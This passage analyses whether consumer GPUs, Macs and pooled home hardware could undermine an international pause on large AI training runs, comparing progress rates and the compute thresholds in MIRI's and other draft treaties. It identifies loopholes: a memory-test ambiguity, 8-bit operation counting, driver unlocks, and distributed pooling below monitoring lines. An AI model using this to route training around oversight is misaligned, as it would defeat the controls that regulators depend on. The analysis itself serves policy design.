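Two objections make the conclusion less certain. First, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with no more than 29 million parameters and extended the trend to runs many thousands of times larger. They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's results. Second, and more basically, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger computers. In a freeze, they would look for methods suited to small runs. The whole field has never tried this at once, so a 1.9-fold yearly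 gain might be too low an estimate if every researcher worked under the same cap.

### How fast followers catch up

Progress is faster for developers catching up to the frontier than these estimates suggest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis index, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less estimated training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average.

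Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. Its training still used 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take one gaming card more than 240 years.

The estimate is very rough. At different score levels, the yearly decline ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is hard to explain except by errors in the data or a few unusual models. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a plausible range from 2 to 200. The rate makes a large difference for home hardware. The next table gives the time until one RTX 4090 could, with a year of training, produce a model that matches Grok 4, if the yearly gain continued until then.

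| Yearly gain | Basis | Years until one card matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 19 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 11 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 4.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.9 |

The last two rows are not believable forecasts. An RTX 5090 has enough memory to train a model of only about 2.5 billion parameters, and for the forecasts to come true, a model of that size would have to do everything a 2025 frontier model can do. The fast rates also describe followers, who know a result is possible, can read how others achieved it and can train on text that stronger models wrote. If large training runs stopped, no stronger models would appear, and followers would lose most of that help as they approached the last frontier models.

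*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that developers with little computing power will keep catching up as long as some progress is shared, but that they could slow down substantially if leading companies keep their innovations secret.

### Better use of models that already exist

Home hardware does best with models that companies published before the freeze. Letting these models reason for longer can get more out of them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Reasoning models also cost more to run, however.

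Distillation would probably be the most useful method, because the best open-weight models are too large for most homes. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens written by a larger one takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than three weeks on one RTX 4090, and with QLoRA the job fits in the card's memory. Generating those tokens would take 16 months on an RTX 5090 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 24 tokens per second, but 20 owners of that card could divide the work and finish in under a month.

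Models small enough to run on home hardware trail the best open models by about six months in general ability. Work like this could close much of that gap during a freeze, even if nobody published a new model. After that, gains would have to come from reinforcement learning and better algorithms.

### How many AI agents home computers could run

AI agents might do the research themselves. METR (2026) lists improvements that AI systems made or helped make in contests such as one to train the smallest GPT-2 quickly. METR says these improvements are hard to compare with human effort and warns that people mostly report successes. A gaming card takes a little over half an hour to run that contest's training job, so an agent could try about 40 changes a day on one card.

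How many agents home computers could run depends on the model. Qwen3.6-35B is a reasonable choice, since even a gaming laptop with an 8 GB graphics card can run it by offloading. The estimate below counts only the 39 million cards with at least 16 GB and assumes each runs one copy of the model, because the cache for an agent's long session can fill much of a card's memory.

| Assumption | Copies running at once |
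|---|---|
| Every card with at least 16 GB runs one | 39 million |
| The cards do this for eight hours a night | 13 million on average |
| One owner in ten takes part | 1.3 million |
| One owner in a hundred takes part | 130,000 |

Owners of 8 GB and 12 GB cards could add as many as 112 million copies to the first row, but many of their computers have too little system memory. The last two rows use the same guesses about participation as the earlier estimate of pooled computing power, so either could be off by a factor of ten.

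A pool of 130,000 agents would be a large but poor research staff. A model that fits on a gaming card is about a year behind the frontier and often fails at tasks that take a person several hours. The copies would also have much the same ideas. Agents that do AI research would need other cards for their experiments, because the model leaves little room on its own card for a training run. If 1.3 million cards were working and half of them ran half-hour experiments, the pool could finish about 30 million experiments a day, but none would show which methods work in large runs.

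A halt to large training runs would still let data centers run existing models, including stronger ones than any home card can hold. Agents on home hardware would therefore matter only if the freeze also kept data-center agents from working on AI research, or if people wanted to hide their work.

### Byrnes's argument that one gaming card is enough

All of these estimates assume that future AI will resemble today's language models. Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain for clues to how advanced AI might work, rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects language models to stall before they can carry out large projects alone, such as founding a company and building it into a big business. He thinks a different, much more efficient learning algorithm remains undiscovered and will lead to superintelligence soon after someone gets it working.

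His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, so he infers that the algorithm can't be very complicated. Humans have developed farming, science and spacecraft with the same brain design.

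Byrnes bases the hardware requirement on estimates of the brain's computing power. His earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 10¹⁴ and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI would need. An RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits. He also estimates that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB, which would fit in the card's memory.

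Training the AI quickly would take more than one card. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the computation that developers used on language models in 2022. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than six years at the sustained speed used above. Byrnes thinks training on one card might take many months, and expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. At full speed, those would finish in a little over three weeks and cost about $17,000 to rent. Training in this scenario therefore needs only a small rented server, and a gaming PC could run the trained AI.

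If Byrnes is right, the floor claim holds completely and a data-center freeze would achieve very little. He expects that tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system once the algorithm is known. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work. A freeze might also push researchers toward the algorithms he fears. He already sees people who want to replace language models presenting themselves as allies of those who campaign against these models.

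The brain estimate may be too low for graphics chips. A commenter on his earlier post objects that synaptic signals are sparse, meaning that only a few connections are active at any moment, and that graphics chips run such circuits very differently from the brain. A graphics chip is fast when it can read parameters in long, orderly blocks and use each several times. If the chip had to fetch one byte per signal, 10¹⁴ signals per second would require 100,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about 100 times what an RTX 4090 has, so matching a brain would take about 100 of these cards. A better algorithm might need far fewer fetches.

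Many researchers also doubt that a much better algorithm remains to be found. Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it. Byrnes answers that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in profitable technologies. He declines to argue for his premise that language models will stall, and they have improved a great deal since he wrote. He expects the new algorithm to arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years.

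The commenter who replied to the post in most detail accepts that a new kind of AI might appear but expects its early versions to be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times the computation of a human childhood, and developers would probably combine them with language models to get useful results sooner. The commenter therefore expects someone with a much larger cluster to build a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. As partial evidence, the commenter estimates that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players.

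This reply is reassuring without a freeze, because the need for a large cluster would give the world some warning. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of human learning come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so a first version that was 1,000 times less efficient would take around 6 × 10²⁵, several times the public estimates for GPT-4. A halt to large runs would block that version, and researchers would have to make the algorithm 1,000 times as efficient using small experiments. At a threefold gain a year, that would take more than six years. Byrnes expects the gap to close far faster, because he thinks such slow gains come from language models' dependence on data and computation. Whether a freeze would delay this kind of AI by years or hardly at all depends on whether he is right.

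## Where pause proposals draw the line between home computers and AI clusters

A halt to large training runs needs a legal definition of "large", and the threshold determines what people may do with their own computers. The line was easier to draw in nuclear treaties because, as one reader of Astral Codex Ten points out, uranium enrichment takes industrial plants, which nobody could confuse with household equipment. AI chips have no such clear boundary, so most pause proposals let people own the chips but limit how many they may keep in one place.

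Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is a full draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

### The two limits in MIRI's draft

The first limit applies to training runs. Anyone may train with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, show its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, the ban on further training starts at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded, but think governments can stop large modifications.

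The second limit, on hardware, requires owners to move any set of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 gigabits per second. That speed is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any home internet connection, and about 400 times the upload speed that Epoch AI assumes for a household.

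An owner with just under the hardware limit of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold for training within weeks but would need years to reach the ban. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s do 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so they reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and the ban at 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit training, which runs twice as fast. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a whole FLOP, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reaches the limits sooner.

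Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory and explains that the limits are meant to leave out most household and personal use.

### What the limits mean for gaming cards

An RTX 5090 does about 420 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 0.42 of an H100-equivalent. Crossing the hardware line would take 38 of these cards, or about 48 of the older RTX 4090s. The table assumes that every machine runs at half its peak 16-bit speed.

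| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (report and approval) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gaming card | 0.06 | 11 years | about 1,100 years |
| One RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 18 months | 150 years |
| Eight RTX 5090s | 3.4 | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| 37 RTX 5090s, the most allowed | 15.7 | 15 days | 4.1 years |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 15 days | 4 years |

MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits good gaming cards, but the average card in homes is about a sixteenth as fast as an H100, so a household would need more than 260 average cards to cross the proposed line.

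Reaching the line costs much less with gaming cards than with data-center chips. At the 2025 launch price, the 38 RTX 5090s needed would cost $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of the equivalent 16 H100s. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 15 electric heaters and enough to overload the wiring in most homes. A home user is therefore unlikely to cross the line by accident, but a small company or a cryptocurrency miner with many cards might.

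Ordinary home training stays far below the first limit, 10²² FLOP. A person could fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on about 60 billion tokens before reaching it. The Puro-2B models, trained from scratch on RTX 5090s, come closer. The more expensive run used about 14,000 card-hours, which implies between 5 × 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Two RTX 5090s training one model continuously for nine months would pass the limit.

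Renting H100s is a faster way to reach the reporting limit. At $3 an hour per chip and half of peak 8-bit speed, 10²² FLOP costs about $8,300. But those chips would be in a monitored data center, so the draft's rules would catch the run.

The draft's wording causes more trouble for gamers than its numerical thresholds do. It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, then lists graphics chips as an example without excluding gaming ones. It also requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. Read literally, this would cover someone selling a used graphics card. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this. They write that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. They ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which a single order of three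 RTX 5090s would exceed.

Two other provisions would affect household goods. The draft treats any chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process as an "advanced computer chip", which includes the main chips in nearly all recent phones, laptops and consoles. Coalition members could trade these chips freely with one another, but sales outside the coalition would need authorization. The draft would also ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues mention that the ban might have to extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Gaming cards might then improve more slowly, if at all.

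A single card most clearly falls under the rules when it is pooled with others. Chips that work together over a network count as one set, so a volunteer's card would be part of a covered cluster if the pool were large enough. The Pluralis-8B run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP and would have needed approval for that amount of computation alone.

### The memory test and three Macs

In April 2026 MIRI added a second hardware test, under which a set of chips also needs monitoring if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). At 12 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 107 billion parameters. MIRI estimated from simulations that the test would nearly double the cost of a large secret training run spread over many small undeclared sites.

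The memory test makes little difference for owners of recent gaming cards. An owner of RTX 5090s would reach the 1,280 GB memory line at 40 cards but would already have crossed the speed line at 38. The test matters more for older cards with a lot of memory. An owner of RTX 3090s would cross the memory line at 54 cards but the speed line only at about 110.

Macs are different because they combine a lot of memory with modest arithmetic speed. Three Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB each have 1,536 GB in total, which exceeds the memory limit. But together they do only about 330 trillion FLOP/s, which is a third of one H100-equivalent, or 2% of the speed limit. At half that speed, they would need about 190 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

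Whether the draft covers these Macs depends on which kind of memory counts. MIRI's explanation of the change refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a specific kind of stacked memory found in data-center chips. Macs use phone and laptop memory, and gaming cards use graphics memory, so neither would count. But the revised definition refers to "accelerator memory", and a lawyer could reasonably read that as including a Mac's unified memory, since the graphics unit can read all of it. The Macs easily meet the other conditions, since they are in one room and their Thunderbolt cables carry more than 25 gigabits per second.

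On that reading, three Macs costing about $67,000 would need registration. So would the four borrowed machines in Geerling's test, which had 1,536 GB of memory in total, but four M5 Ultra machines with 256 GB each would not. Scher and colleagues expect that some owners of small clusters would have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely. A person who bought the Macs to keep a model private would then lose the main benefit of owning them.

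This looks like a drafting mistake, which MIRI could easily fix by applying the memory test only to sets of chips that also exceed some low speed, such as one H100-equivalent. Three Macs would then be exempt, and machines that slow are of little use for training a large model.

### Research has no minimum size

The draft gives households an allowance for hardware and training runs, but none for research. It restricts research into training improvements that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or sharply reduce the computation they need. It also restricts research into alternatives to machine learning and into decentralized training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. A coalition body would sort restricted research into work that researchers may do under monitoring and work that nobody may do, publish, fund or teach.

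A discovery made on one gaming card could therefore break the rules even if the card and the run were legal. The contest to train the smallest GPT-2 quickly raises the same problem. Its contestants use eight H100s, half the hardware threshold, and at least one of their methods has since been used in a large model. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but not general training methods.

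Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research. They expect enforcement to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and contact with people who have the necessary skills, of whom there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands. This might work for professionals, since most of them want legal jobs, but it would work less well for a hobbyist with a new idea and no employer, because inspectors wouldn't think to interview them.

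### Other proposals

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same 16-chip line, which it calls "likely still safe for some time". According to a footnote, 16 is twice the limit the book mentions as clearly safe, so the book's figure is eight chips. Eight H100s are as fast as 19 RTX 5090s.

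The companion is less strict than MIRI's later draft about medium-sized runs. If its agency didn't respond to a developer's report of such a run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. MIRI's draft requires inspectors to approve each run explicitly.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, also bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP but starts regulating at 10²¹. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, set no limit on how many chips a person may own. Governments would report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, meaning powerful chips that can build a system above 10²¹ FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at half speed could pass that threshold in about nine months, so this gaming card arguably qualifies. Both Puro-2B runs would have been regulated.

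Miotti's treaty also counts only 32-bit operations, the unit that favored gaming cards in the estimates of home computing power. This creates a loophole because AI developers mostly train at 16 or 8 bits, and the treaty doesn't explain how to convert those operations. If it counted them by their number of bits, a developer could do four times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones under the same cap. MIRI's rule avoids this by counting every operation in full.

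Current laws use much higher thresholds than pause proposals and impose lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither law would affect any model a household could train.

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes a temporary cut in the world's computing power. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favors speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Windows Central quotes his aim of being able to reduce available computing power worldwide by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. One method is to build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, which would keep running only with regular approval from international bodies. Consumer hardware would be exempt from this requirement.

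The proposed percentage cuts work only if home machines don't count as available computing power. Home graphics cards add up to about 12 million H100-equivalents and data centers to perhaps 50 million by the end of 2026, so switching off every data center would cut the total by about 81%. Buterin's figure is more reasonable if it covers only computing power that someone could put to work on AI. A 99% cut would leave data centers with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the optimistic estimate of what a pool of paid gamers could supply. Home hardware would then matter about as much as the remaining data center hardware, except for training.

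### The case for a lower line

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. Scher and colleagues chose a training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP because models trained below it with mid-2025 methods don't seem dangerous to them. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have looked harmless so far. But methods would keep improving until a treaty took effect, so a threshold that looked safe when drafted might not be safe by then. Scher and colleagues allow for lowering the hardware line to eight H100-equivalents.

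They resist going much lower because small clusters are hard to find. They think authorities could easily locate data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their schedule allows 100 days to register every cluster above 100 chips, since a cluster of 100 would need 117 days to reach the banned amount of training compute. It allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips and lists "Never" for a single H100.

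A line low enough to cover one 24 GB card would also affect many more people, requiring roughly 4 million owners to register. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, relays a list of possible controls that includes tracking consumer sales. That would burden owners less than registration, but it would not cover cards already in homes.

Some possible algorithmic discoveries would make any line between home computers and AI clusters ineffective. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one RTX 5090 could do the training in under six days. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like algorithm is higher, but a small rented server could still handle it. One reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit in that range. To address this possibility, MIRI's draft would restrict research into such algorithms, but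 that is also hard to enforce.

### The case for a higher line

Another reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and caused no catastrophe, so the reader treated frontier models as the level to stay below. The reader then lowered the figure to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to allow for a tenfold improvement in methods. With chips running at half of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a secret project would need 50 years to do that much computation on 63 chips.

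A MIRI researcher answered that the gap between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ explains most of the disagreement, and that the calculation should use 8-bit speed, which halves the allowance to 32 chips. An owner of 64 H100s could cross the threshold for MIRI's ban in about a year at 16-bit speed, or in six months at 8-bit speed.

The weakest part of the reader's calculation is that it allows for only a tenfold improvement in algorithms over a 50-year ban. Earlier studies estimated a threefold improvement each year, which would reach tenfold in just over two years. The allowance would make sense only if the pause stopped nearly all progress in algorithms.

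A higher line would do little for households, since almost none own even two H100-equivalents. It would most help university laboratories and small companies, which own clusters of this size and would have to let inspectors in or move their machines under MIRI's draft.

### A line that falls over time

A fixed computing threshold becomes looser every year if training methods keep improving. Miotti's proposed treaty provides for yearly reviews, with the expectation that the thresholds will fall. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to warn that within a few years widespread consumer computers would become dangerous, and that no tolerable inspection system could cover them.

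The table shows how far a line of 16 H100-equivalents would fall if governments lowered it just enough to keep pace with the gains described earlier. The three rates are for runs of fixed size, language models in general, and developers catching up with the frontier.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Line after one year | After two years | After three years | Years until the line reaches one RTX 5090 |
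|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 8.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 | 1.3 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a pause, because there would be no leaders for followers to learn from. The first row may be more accurate if, as Forethought argues, a cap on run size also slows the discovery of better methods. Even then, the line would reach the best gaming cards within six years, while MIRI wants a pause that could last for decades.

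The household exemption in MIRI's draft agreement depends on its ban on research that would improve AI methods. If methods stop improving, the threshold can stay at 16 H100-equivalents and gamers can keep their cards. A government that refused to restrict research would eventually have to choose between inspecting homes and accepting that the pause no longer worked.

Scher and colleagues warn that controls on training will not be enough once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run. If the model's weights were public and it fitted on a gaming card, even a threshold of one H100-equivalent would come too late. This is one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

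### Cards that are good for games and poor for AI

Another approach would be to sort chips by design. Nvidia already does some of this for commercial reasons, to keep cheap gaming cards from replacing expensive data-center chips.

The most visible difference is the link between cards. Nvidia's RTX 3090 had a connector for a fast direct link to a second card. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 don't, so they exchange data through the PC's ordinary expansion slots, at up to 64 GB/s in each direction for the RTX 5090. An H100 can exchange data with other H100s at 900 GB/s, counting both directions. The slower connection hurts the training of models split between cards but hardly affects inference.

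Reducing the memory on gaming cards would limit inference more directly. Most games run well with 8 to 16 GB, so Nvidia could stop selling gaming cards with more. New cards could then no longer hold the 27-billion-parameter models that fit on a 24 GB card, but their owners could still run mixture-of-experts models of about that size by offloading part of the model to system memory. The Chinese workshops that upgrade gaming cards could also add memory back, and a limit on graphics cards would not affect Macs and mini PCs.

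A third option is to remove the circuits for low-precision arithmetic. MIRI's draft already lists restrictions on numerical precision as a way to separate AI from other work in monitored data centers. An RTX 4090 without these circuits would do about 83 trillion FLOP/s, down from 330 trillion at 16 bits. Training would take four times as long, and someone would need about 190 cards to cross MIRI's line. Many games would also look or run worse, because they now use neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

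Makers could design gaming cards that are bad at training, but this would barely affect one person chatting with a model at home, because memory speed limits that use. The only way to slow such chats is to slow the memory, and games need fast memory as much as AI does. There is therefore no obvious way to make a card that runs games well but small models badly.

Nvidia's license terms draw the line according to where its gaming cards are used. They ban the cards' software in data centers, except for cryptocurrency mining, and don't restrict home users. The ban works on companies that have lawyers and a relationship with Nvidia to protect. MIRI's hardware line is similar, since it also depends on how many chips are together and not on what each chip was made for. A treaty could give the license's distinction the force of law, but enforcing it would still require counting the cards.

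Software locks on gaming cards have failed before. In February 2021, when miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limiter. It put a stronger version on several other cards that May, but a year later mining software had restored their full speed. Nvidia's drivers also stopped the RTX 4090 from sending data directly to another card, until a small American company published a modified driver in 2024 that allowed it.

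Mining was easier to limit than AI because Ethereum miners all ran one published calculation with a distinctive pattern of memory use, while AI models use the same matrix multiplication that games use to sharpen their images. A limiter for AI would have to tell a game's neural network from a chatbot's. The surest method would be to let the card run only networks that its maker had approved, as Sony and Microsoft do with software on their consoles. That would also shut out scientists, video editors and other people who write their own programs for graphics cards.

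A lock that determined owners couldn't defeat would need security built into the chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by governments would take two to five years to develop, and they have seen little progress since it appeared. A lock that only had to resist hobbyists might be ready sooner. Either lock would apply only to new cards, and the 200 million already in homes would stay in use for perhaps three to six more years. If AI methods became three times more efficient each year, a limit lowered to keep pace would probably fall below the computing power of a single RTX 5090 before the last unlocked cards wore out.
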